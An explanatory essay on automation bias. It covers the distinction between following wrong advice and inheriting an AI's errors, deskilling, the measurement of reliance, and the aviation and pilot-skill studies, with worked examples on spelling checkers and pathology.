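# Automation bias and whether reliance on AI entrenches bias in human reasoning

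## What is automation bias, and what would it mean for it to entrench bias?

Automation bias is people's tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and other evidence too little. Any system that gives a person a recommendation, alarm, label or answer is a decision aid. This includes AI systems such as chatbots, as well as cockpit alarms, spelling checkers and programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays. People use these aids because most are right most of the time. Automation bias shows up when the aid is wrong and the person could have found that out by checking.

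Psychologists have known about automation bias since the 1990s. A stronger, more recent claim is that relying on AI changes people, so that they keep making its mistakes, lose skill or think less well after they stop using it. If that is true, switching off a faulty system does not undo the harm. Whether it is true depends a good deal on which of these changes we mean and how long a change must last to count as "entrenched".

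### The terms, with a spelling checker

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, both of which can happen with a spelling checker. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer types "form" for "from", the checker ignores it because both are real words, and the letter goes out with the mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid recommended it, as when the writer mistypes "definitely" and accepts the checker's suggestion of "defiantly". Complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works, may contribute to either error. A complacent writer might stop reading letters through before sending them. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, but it concerns how closely a person monitors the system, not how much weight they give its output when making a decision.

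Now suppose the checker runs on AI and makes a systematic error, substituting "discrete", meaning separate, whenever the writer types "discreet", meaning tactful. A systematic error in an AI's outputs is called AI bias. It includes prejudice, as when a hiring program marks women down, but it also includes errors that have nothing to do with prejudice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) gives the elementary case of an image classifier that keeps misreading one pattern of coloured pixels. Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault in how a person uses the machine. Bias inheritance occurs when a person repeats the AI's systematic error in a decision made without the AI, as when the writer later writes "a discrete enquiry" by hand.

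Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. It is not an error. A writer who leaves spelling to a spell checker has more attention left for what the letter says. The possible harm comes later. According to Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a tool may reduce learning when it replaces the reasoning or memory work through which people acquire a skill.

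Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on an aid, as when the writer could once spell "accommodate" but no longer can. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review of AI in medicine, credits Berzin and Topol with describing two related risks alongside it. In "never-skilling", the person never develops the skill, like a child who has always used a spell checker. In "mis-skilling", the person learns a distorted version of the skill from the aid's errors, which comes close to bias inheritance. A single low score on a spelling test could reflect any of the three.

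### Where the idea came from

The term "automation bias" comes from research on cockpits that Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, carried out in the 1990s. By 1996 it appeared in the subtitle of a NASA paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. The aviation industry had automated flight systems largely to reduce human error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka argued that automated aids might instead create new types of error, which she divided into omissions and commissions. She counted following an aid as a commission error only if the person did so "at the expense of verifying it against other available information" or despite information that contradicted it, a condition that later writers sometimes drop. By this definition, someone who follows a usually reliable aid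 and has nothing to check it against is not showing automation bias, even if the aid turns out to be wrong.

To measure the effect, one of her experiments had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. But the aided students did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. So people can show strong automation bias when an aid fails, even if the aid improves their performance overall.

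In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and distinguished it from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, as when a writer turns off a spell checker because it underlines every surname. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance. A remedy for misuse that only makes people distrust an aid may lead to disuse instead. Lisanne Bainbridge had already raised the worry that people lose skills through automation in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983.

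### The stronger claim

Mosier and Skitka described errors that happen while people are using an aid. Vicente and Matute, psychologists at Deusto University, studied what happens afterward. They concluded from experiments with a simulated diagnostic task that biased recommendations can "influence human behaviour in the long term", and that people reproduce an AI's biases "even time after the end of their collaboration" with it. But the unaided part of the task followed the aided part within the same session, so "long term" greatly overstates the interval. In the paper's abstract, they state more precisely that participants' responses mimicked the bias when the AI was no longer making suggestions.

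Other papers use similar language. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites the Deusto result to support the claim that interacting with AI can have a lasting effect on people's decision strategies. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems "learn to be more biased themselves".

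Press coverage went further, with the headline of Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* claiming that people "Keep It after They Stop Using the Algorithm". The article quotes Matute as "very worried" about a loop in which biased AI makes people more biased and those people build more biased AI. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, thought the result suggested that even brief contact with a faulty model could have lasting effects. Another psychologist, Celeste Kidd, thought police officials in Santa Cruz, California, might have absorbed the likely bias of crime-prediction software over years of use, but this is conjecture about a setting the experiments did not study. In the same article, Joseph Kvedar, editor of *npj Digital Medicine*, pointed out that the study involved neither trained medical professionals nor approved diagnostic software, and saw very limited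 implications for physicians.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, is more careful. It says that people show automation bias in some contexts, including with new AI tools. It says only that reliance on AI "may" harm critical thinking and memory, and it calls the research nascent. It also cites the lack of long-term evidence as a reason why policymakers struggle to tell short-term adjustment from lasting change. That caution fits the Deusto evidence better than the headline does, because observing an after-effect within a session doesn't show that it lasts.

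### Four claims that are easy to run together

Sentences such as "AI makes people biased" or "AI rots the mind" can stand for any of the following.

1. People follow wrong advice while the aid is on.
2. People repeat the aid's specific errors after it is off.
3. People lose skill at the task.
4. People's general reasoning changes, or their willingness to think.

Academic writing also blurs the difference between accepting a system's error in the moment and retaining it afterwards. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to overweight recommendations, check less and "inherit system errors". "Inherit" could mean either, and the paper's next paragraph moves on to offloading and a weaker capacity to work unaided.

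A writer who accepts the spelling checker's "discrete" without reading it has followed wrong advice, but may have learned nothing and may well still write "discreet" correctly by hand. To repeat the error without the checker, the writer must have retained something of it. In that case, the writer has learned one wrong spelling but otherwise spells as well as before. The Deusto participants seemed to fit this pattern. They misclassified one kind of image and almost none of the others, which is hard to describe as a general loss of skill at the task.

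Deskilling does not require a biased aid. A spell checker that never makes mistakes could still leave its user unable to spell. Evidence of deskilling is therefore not evidence that people have adopted an AI's errors, and a more accurate AI would not necessarily prevent it. Heavy reliance also does not guarantee a loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners with access to an AI assistant did not score significantly lower on a later unaided test than learners without one. Asking the assistant for the full answer was associated with later test performance, and the paper attributes the risk to this rather than to access itself. But learners chose when to ask for a full answer, so the association may partly reflect differences between the learners who asked and those who did not.

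The hardest step to support is the one from losing a skill to reasoning worse in general, since someone can spell poorly and still judge arguments well. The usual evidence comes from surveys in which heavier AI users score lower on critical thinking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that data from a single point in time do not establish a decline in skill. People who dislike hard thinking may use more AI in the first place. Experiments can provide better evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) examines persistence, meaning willingness to keep trying at a task, and later unaided performance. Its discussion warns that sustained AI use risks eroding "essential cognitive and motivational capacities", but the assistance in its experiments was brief and the unaided test came immediately afterwards.

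Reliance on AI entrenches bias in the strict sense only if people carry the AI's systematic error into decisions they make without it, and keep doing so long after they last used it. It entrenches bias in human *reasoning* only if the error also spreads beyond the kind of case in which they picked it up.

### How to test what remains when the aid is gone

To test whether an aid has after-effects, researchers usually use a withdrawal design, in which they give people the aid, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of a comparison group or with an earlier baseline. Performance while people are still using the aid can't establish after-effects.

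Wu and colleagues, for example, had 124 participants solve puzzles in which five logical clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked without help in the first and last phases. In the 20-minute middle phase, one randomly chosen group still had no help, while two other groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of an object, at a low or high penalty in points. The AI was always right. From the first phase to the last, the number of correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-penalty group and 1.32 in the low-penalty group. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but the low-penalty group needed about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. For people who had used the AI, a forecast based on middle-phase scores overestimated their later unaided performance.

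Did the AI cost these people skill? That depends on the comparison. Measured against their own starting point, all three groups improved, so there is no sign of deskilling. Measured against the group without AI, the low-cost group seems to have learned less, though the difference in gains was statistically weak (it passed only a lenient one-sided test at the 10 per cent level). Di Santi and Florida propose to track people with repeated "AI-off" tests and to compute a drift rate,

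drift = (unaided score at time 2 − unaided score at time 1) / (time 2 − time 1),

where a negative value signals deterioration. On the puzzle data this rate would be positive for every group, and the learning that the low-cost group may have missed would not show. A comparison group brings that out, but it cannot by itself show that anyone got worse than before.

The measured effect of AI practice also depends on the comparison group. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing people who check factual claims with AI, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose people later judge 70 per cent of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70 per cent after practising without it, and 60 per cent after no practice. The effect of AI practice is then 0 points compared with ordinary practice and +10 compared with none. Suppose also that, right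 after practice, people score 20 points higher with the tool than without it. Trattner calls this gap the tool-removal cost but stresses that it does not measure skill loss. The letter-writer makes more mistakes on the day the checker breaks because the checker had been catching them, and the writer's own spelling may not have changed.

The puzzle study took a median of 56 minutes from start to finish, with only short breaks between phases, so its last phase measured an immediate after-effect. People who scored poorly at that point may have learned the AI's error, or they may have needed time to take control of the task again. Vicente and Matute offer both explanations for their own data. The second problem would presumably fade with practice. Trattner suggests waiting, for example, 7 to 14 days before the main test, and adds that even a test after one week does not establish effects over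 months.

The last question is whether the later task was the same or new. If the test repeats old items, people may just remember the answers. New items of the same kind, such as fresh puzzles with the same rules, test near transfer. Far transfer means using the same strategy in a different domain. The right test depends on the claim. Testing whether the letter-writer has picked up the spelling checker's error requires dictating a sentence that contains "discreet". Testing for deskilling requires a range of other words that the writer used to spell correctly. A spelling test can't show whether years of using the checker have made the writer a less careful thinker.

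## Why do people accept wrong advice, and how could the effect outlast the aid?

Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, and an AI program suggests 60 per cent when the right answer is 40. (The task comes from an experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*.) The pathologist has to look at the image as well as the AI's estimate, decide whether the estimate needs checking, and settle on a figure. Psychologists have proposed a different cause of error for each of these steps.

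### From the advice to the answer

The pathologist may hardly look at the image. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which most researchers had treated separately, and argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. After weeks of good results from the program, a busy pathologist may glance at the image and turn to the next patient's notes. If the program then fails to flag a problem, the pathologist is likely to miss it too (an omission error). If it displays a wrong figure, the pathologist may accept it because they pay too little attention to the contrary evidence on the screen (a commission error). Both experts and novices were prone to complacency, and simple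 practice did not overcome it.

The attention account best explains automation bias in busy people. But researchers have also found the bias in people with only one task, and Rosbach and colleagues mention that this may be because an aid's output is hard to verify.

How closely people watch an aid also depends on how much they trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators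 in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

Trust that matches a program's average accuracy can still be too high for some tasks. Suppose the program is right 95 per cent of the time on common tissue and 70 per cent of the time on a rare type. A pathologist who trusts it equally on both will overtrust it on the rare type. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has low functional specificity, because it reflects the system as a whole and not its separate functions. They also describe poor resolution, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

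People who trust automation more can be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using.

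Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a mathematical model so far explored only in simulations, gives a simple formula for how trust changes with experience:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the number of observed verdicts that would carry as much weight with the person as the stated figure. If someone hears that an aid is 90 per cent reliable, gives that statement the weight of 20 verdicts, and then sees 40 correct verdicts in a row, their estimate rises to (18 + 40)/60, or about 97 per cent. This update is reasonable if the person learns each time whether the aid was right, as people in Trattner's setting do. A pathologist who accepts the aid's figures unchecked and never hears the outcome may count unnoticed errors as successes, and their trust will then rise for no good reason.

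Even so, trust is a poor measure of reliance, because people may distrust an aid and still rely on it when they have no time to do anything else. A survey in which users say they trust a chatbot therefore doesn't measure how often they accept its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experimental papers and found no agreed way of measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately.

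Checking advice also takes time and effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh this effort against the benefit of getting the answer right. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation along with the AI's answer accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance because checking it took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, as did higher pay for accuracy.

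These results count against the view that overreliance is simply how human minds work. But participants in the maze studies have no other task, so the studies don't test Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which tasks compete for attention. The two accounts may also overlap, since looking away from a usually reliable aid can be a sensible use of limited attention.

Checking a chatbot's answer often takes little effort. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that users of many older decision aids had no practical way to verify a recommendation when they had to decide, while a chatbot user can quickly look the matter up, regenerate the answer or ask for the reasoning. Only looking it up is independent of the chatbot. Yet in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 38 per cent of respondents said they always verify what a chatbot gives them, while 51 per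 cent said they do so selectively and 11 per cent never. One respondent was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when their own knowledge was less helpful, and when the answer seemed illogical, which is close to the cost-benefit account. Others checked when an answer looked strange, but that habit will miss plausible errors, which most need checking.

Finally the pathologist has to combine the program's 60 with their own impression. Here the proposed cause of error is anchoring, in which the first piece of information a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can do this. Anchoring therefore doesn't require trust in automation, and a figure scribbled on the slide by a stranger might have a similar effect. Researchers often measure the influence of advice as

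weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images on their own, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. An expert who first estimated 40, saw the AI's estimate of 60 and settled on 50 would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

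Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring bias. I­t is weaker evidence than that, because they also note that moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational. (People typically move only about 30 per cent of the way.) The best weight depends on how accurate each party is. If both make independent errors that average out to zero, the squared error of the combined estimate is smallest, on average, when

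weight on the aid = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (aid's typical error)²]

With typical errors of 10 percentage points for the pathologist and 5 for the program, the best weight for the program's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. A pathologist who split the difference would be giving the program too little weight. An experiment can show anchoring only if it uses a number that people have good reason to ignore.

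### When following the aid is sensible

The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a person working alone gets 850 of 1,000 cases right, the aid gets 950 right, and their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. On average, the cases divide as follows.

| | Person alone right | Person alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
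| Aid wrong | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Someone who always follows the aid makes 50 errors, compared with 150 when working alone. Without the aid, they would have avoided about 42 of those 50. A researcher who counts only accepted wrong advice will find those 42 and may conclude that the person relies on the aid too much, but this count leaves out the errors that following the aid prevented, which number about 142.

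If the person tries to be more independent by overruling the aid in a random fifth of their disagreements, accepted errors of this kind fall from about 42 to 34. But total errors rise from 50 to 70, because the aid was right in most of the cases where the person overruled it. The number of commission errors alone therefore doesn't show that reliance is irrational, and a fall in that number doesn't show better judgement.

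Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this confusion in published research. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet when researchers look for the reason, they mostly find people accepting wrong recommendations, which by the usual definition means that people follow it too much. Guo and colleagues propose defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and over-reliance as a higher probability than a rational decision-maker would have with the same information.

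In the example, the person and the aid disagree in 185 cases, and the aid is right in 77 per cent of them. If nothing about a case indicates which of the two is right, it is rational to follow the aid in all 185.

Usually there is a clue, such as a blurred image or a type of tissue that the aid handles badly. A person who could tell perfectly which of the two was right would make only 7.5 errors. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from the best achievable result into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people to be more sceptical might reduce reliance loss, but it wouldn't help someone who already follows the aid at the right rate and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

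The perfect discriminator must first judge all 1,000 cases alone to find the 185 disagreements. Doing so leads to about 42 fewer errors, or about one for every 24 cases. That would be worth the effort for cancer diagnoses but probably not for film recommendations.

All these figures depend on the person's errors being independent of the aid's. If people and aids find the same cases hard, the person would have rescued fewer than 42, and there is even less reason to overrule the aid. The figures also depend on the aid being good. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants had fact-checking tools, and a chatbot gave each of them correct answers only half the time. Always following that chatbot would be a poor policy for anyone who knew its record. But following an aid without checking can still be a good policy if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, even though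 the resulting errors fit Skitka's definition because contrary evidence was available.

### Four ways an effect could outlast the aid

All of this could stop when someone switches the aid off. A pathologist who accepted the program's figures because checking seemed a waste of time might start counting cells again. An effect can outlast the aid only if something about the person has changed. At least four kinds of change are possible, and they would produce different patterns of error.

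| What carries over | Errors to expect | Time away from the aid | Effect of feedback | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's wrong rule | The aid's own mistake, in the same direction | Errors stay until the person forgets or replaces the rule | Case-by-case correction should remove them | Similar cases |
| Slow return of attention | Missed events and slips in no consistent direction | Errors fade soon after the person takes over | May speed recovery, but is not essential | Little or none |
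| Lost practice | Mistakes wherever the task needs the skill | Errors stay or increase until the person practises | Helps mainly if the person attempts the task first | Other tasks that use the skill |
| Changed expectations of effort or ability | Skipped questions, hasty answers, misplaced confidence | Errors fade as experience corrects the expectation | Should correct confidence more easily than unwillingness | Possibly unrelated tasks |

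**The aid's wrong rule.** Someone who sees many of an aid's answers may work out a rule from them. Suppose a tissue sample counts as diseased when more than half its cells are dark, but the AI calls it diseased from 40 per cent upwards. A person who picks up the AI's threshold will later misjudge a sample with 45 per cent dark cells, even if they never saw the AI classify one like it. They will still be right about samples with 10 or 90 per cent, because both thresholds give the same answer there. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shifted threshold of this kind could explain results from Vicente and Matute's group, in which errors extended to ambiguous images that people had not seen before.

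Correct feedback on individual cases should move the threshold back, although improvement can be hard to interpret. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students worked with AI advice and then without it. Students who had received feedback on each case later got 56 per cent of one set of cases right, against 48 and 46 per cent in two groups without feedback. But the correct answer to every case in that set was "positive", and on the remaining cases the feedback group did worse (74 per cent, against 78 and 80). They may have learned to recognise the condition or just said "positive" more often, so a test for a learned rule needs cases on both sides of the threshold.

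**Slow return of attention.** A person who has left the monitoring to an aid may need time to start looking again. If so, errors should cluster just after the aid goes off and fade as attention returns. They should also show no special tendency to match the AI's mistakes, because a distracted person has no particular reason to repeat them. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation that reproduces both complacency and the way that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice does not cure complacency concerns people who still have the automation, so it doesn't count against this explanation. If errors made without the aid keep matching the AI's for weeks, slow return of attention can't be the explanation.

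An aid can also deprive people of practice by doing the task for them. Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial used trained athletes. The correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient, but someone who copies it from an assistant doesn't practise checking whether the people in a study resemble the people in the claim, a check they could also apply to a claim about a reading app.

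In Trattner's model, each genuine check adds one unit of strength to the relevant rule, even if the person gets the answer wrong, while reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit. This strength fades with time. If the fraction were a tenth and nothing faded, a person who checked 90 per cent of 40 claims would gain 36.4 units, and a person who checked 30 per cent would gain 14.8. Since people check less when an aid seems reliable, they could learn less from an aid that is always right than from one that sometimes errs. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. It should disappear when people can't do the task without checking.

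Both people in this example read a correct explanation after every claim, so feedback alone doesn't protect the one who rarely checks. Time away from the aid helps only if the person uses it to practise. The size of the loss depends heavily on that fraction, and Trattner concedes that it may not be small for novices, who learn well from worked examples. The type of help should matter too. Wu and colleagues asked whether learners keep solving puzzles on their own while AI help is available. They cite chess research by Poulidis and others in which the effect of AI assistance depended on whether it prescribed a move or directed the player's attention, which still leaves the player to find the move.

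People may keep their skill but use it less because their expectations have changed. After a period of instant answers, ordinary effort can seem unreasonable, which may explain why participants in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gave up more often once they lost the AI. People may also misjudge their own ability after using AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone, and real-time feedback reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

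Of the four routes, this one could most easily affect unrelated tasks, because a person can carry an expectation about effort from arithmetic to reading. It might also be the easiest to reverse. If the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues applies to unaided work, paying people more for correct answers should restore much of the lost performance in those who have merely stopped trying, but much less in those who never learned the skill.

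A person can undergo more than one of these changes, and an overall score may hide them. Someone who has learned a wrong threshold but become quicker on easy cases could score the same as before. The timing of tests can also mislead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a gap between former AI users and a comparison group can shrink because the users recover or because the comparison group gets worse. To know whether an effect has faded, researchers need to follow both groups and report their scores separately.

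## What do the aviation studies show?

In the aviation experiments of the 1990s, researchers counted the errors people made while an automated aid was running. In later studies, researchers measured how well pilots flew with the automation switched off.

### Errors with the aid on

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which people were supposed to catch themselves. They caught fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues presented these results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. The results fit the attention account of complacency.

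In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew-alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays warnings, falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

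These pilots had other indicators to check, and they rejected the idea of shutting down the engine as a precaution, even though ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing the use of a healthy engine. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, so teaching it to them again would probably not have helped much.

Some pilots also remembered several indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and takes it as a sign that experience can mislead pilots, because they see what they expect to see. The memories may also have formed later, when the pilots had to explain what they had done. Either way, a pilot who remembers a false alarm as a confirmed fire will count it in the system's favour, and may trust the next alarm more than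 the record warrants. This is the closest these experiments come to showing an effect that outlasts the aid, but nobody tested whether remembering one decision this way changed the next.

No unaided group faced the false fire alarm, so the results can't show how many errors the automation caused. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists. The article gives no sample size or other details, so those percentages are weak evidence.

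The experiment with 80 students that Skitka described to NASA is a better comparison. She, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* The students flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. The researchers told the aided students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong prompt at another 6. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the wrong prompts, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

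Skitka's averages also make it possible to work out what the aid gained and cost the students:

| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong prompt | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would reduce the total number of correct responses. They probably wouldn't, because people would presumably rely less on an aid that failed so often.

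The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it gave notice of 81 per cent of events when it actually gave notice of 94 per cent. They still relied on it, which supports the earlier point that how much people trust an aid can differ from how much they rely on it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The aid also did not seem to free much attention for other work. Students who had it steered no more accurately than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

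Airliners have two pilots, and a second person might catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Averaged over all conditions, crews missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong prompts. A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The result may understate how much a trained co-pilot would help, because the student co-pilots were also working through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. Skitka reports that automation bias also appeared in a parallel study with professional crews, but that study had no one-person crews, so it can't show whether a second pilot helped.

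Skitka also varied the students' training. Those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong prompts (an average of 2.59, versus 3.84 after normal training), but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, probably because nothing cued them to check. Mosier notes that in the 1998 study, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

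The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites omission and commission errors in settings such as aviation, and notes that the systems involved were not based on AI. The experiments still show that overreliance can occur even when accurate contrary evidence is on the same screen. Their exact error rates are less useful elsewhere, because a student watching four gauges has an infallible source to check against, which somebody asking a chatbot for legal advice usually lacks.

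### Bainbridge's argument

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described a harm that builds up more slowly than these errors. Designers automate a task partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. An operator who seldom does the task by hand loses the physical skill. The operator also gets worse at diagnosing problems, since people recall knowledge more readily when they use it often. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

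Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because operators get less practice when it rarely fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that operators at the time were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have.

For this argument to apply to pilots, their skills have to fade without practice, and supervising the automation has to be a poor substitute for that practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at the thinking that goes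 with instrument flying, such as recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots, by contrast, fly regularly. The 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. Many airlines let pilots sometimes switch the automation off. Pilots are also supposed to follow what it does, for example by making their own rough calculation of when to begin a descent. Doing this might preserve their skills, but if they "set it and forget it", one would expect the thinking skills to fade as they did in 1971.

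### What pilots could still do by hand

Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots each spend about five hours in a 747 simulator and varied how much automation was available. To test handling, they had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), and by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two pilots said they practiced even occasionally with all of this automation off.

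The pilots still flew quite well. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases on autopilot, 23 per cent by hand with the flight director and 15 per cent by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The difference was clearer in the missed approach, when the pilot gives up on landing and climbs away. Pilots made speed errors in 38 per cent of cases with the flight director and 6 per cent without it. If lost handling skill were the main problem, one would expect them to do worse without the flight director.

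The pilots did worse at navigation. The flight management computer normally keeps track of the route, but Casner and colleagues made the pilots navigate by radio beacon instead. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon and set the course to it correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Most of the serious mistakes happened when pilots didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" to build and update this mental picture of the flight.

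The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally alert pilots to faulty instruments and then introduced three faults, with these results:

| Percentage of pilots who | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 69 | 63 | 94 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75 | 38 | 94 |
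| Diagnosed the problem | 81 | 56 | 94 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults but many had trouble responding to them, so these are not simply omission errors. All five pilots who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who did check. Those seven may have checked too late or not known how to interpret what they saw. With the false airspeed, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only 5 added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times before they solved the problem.

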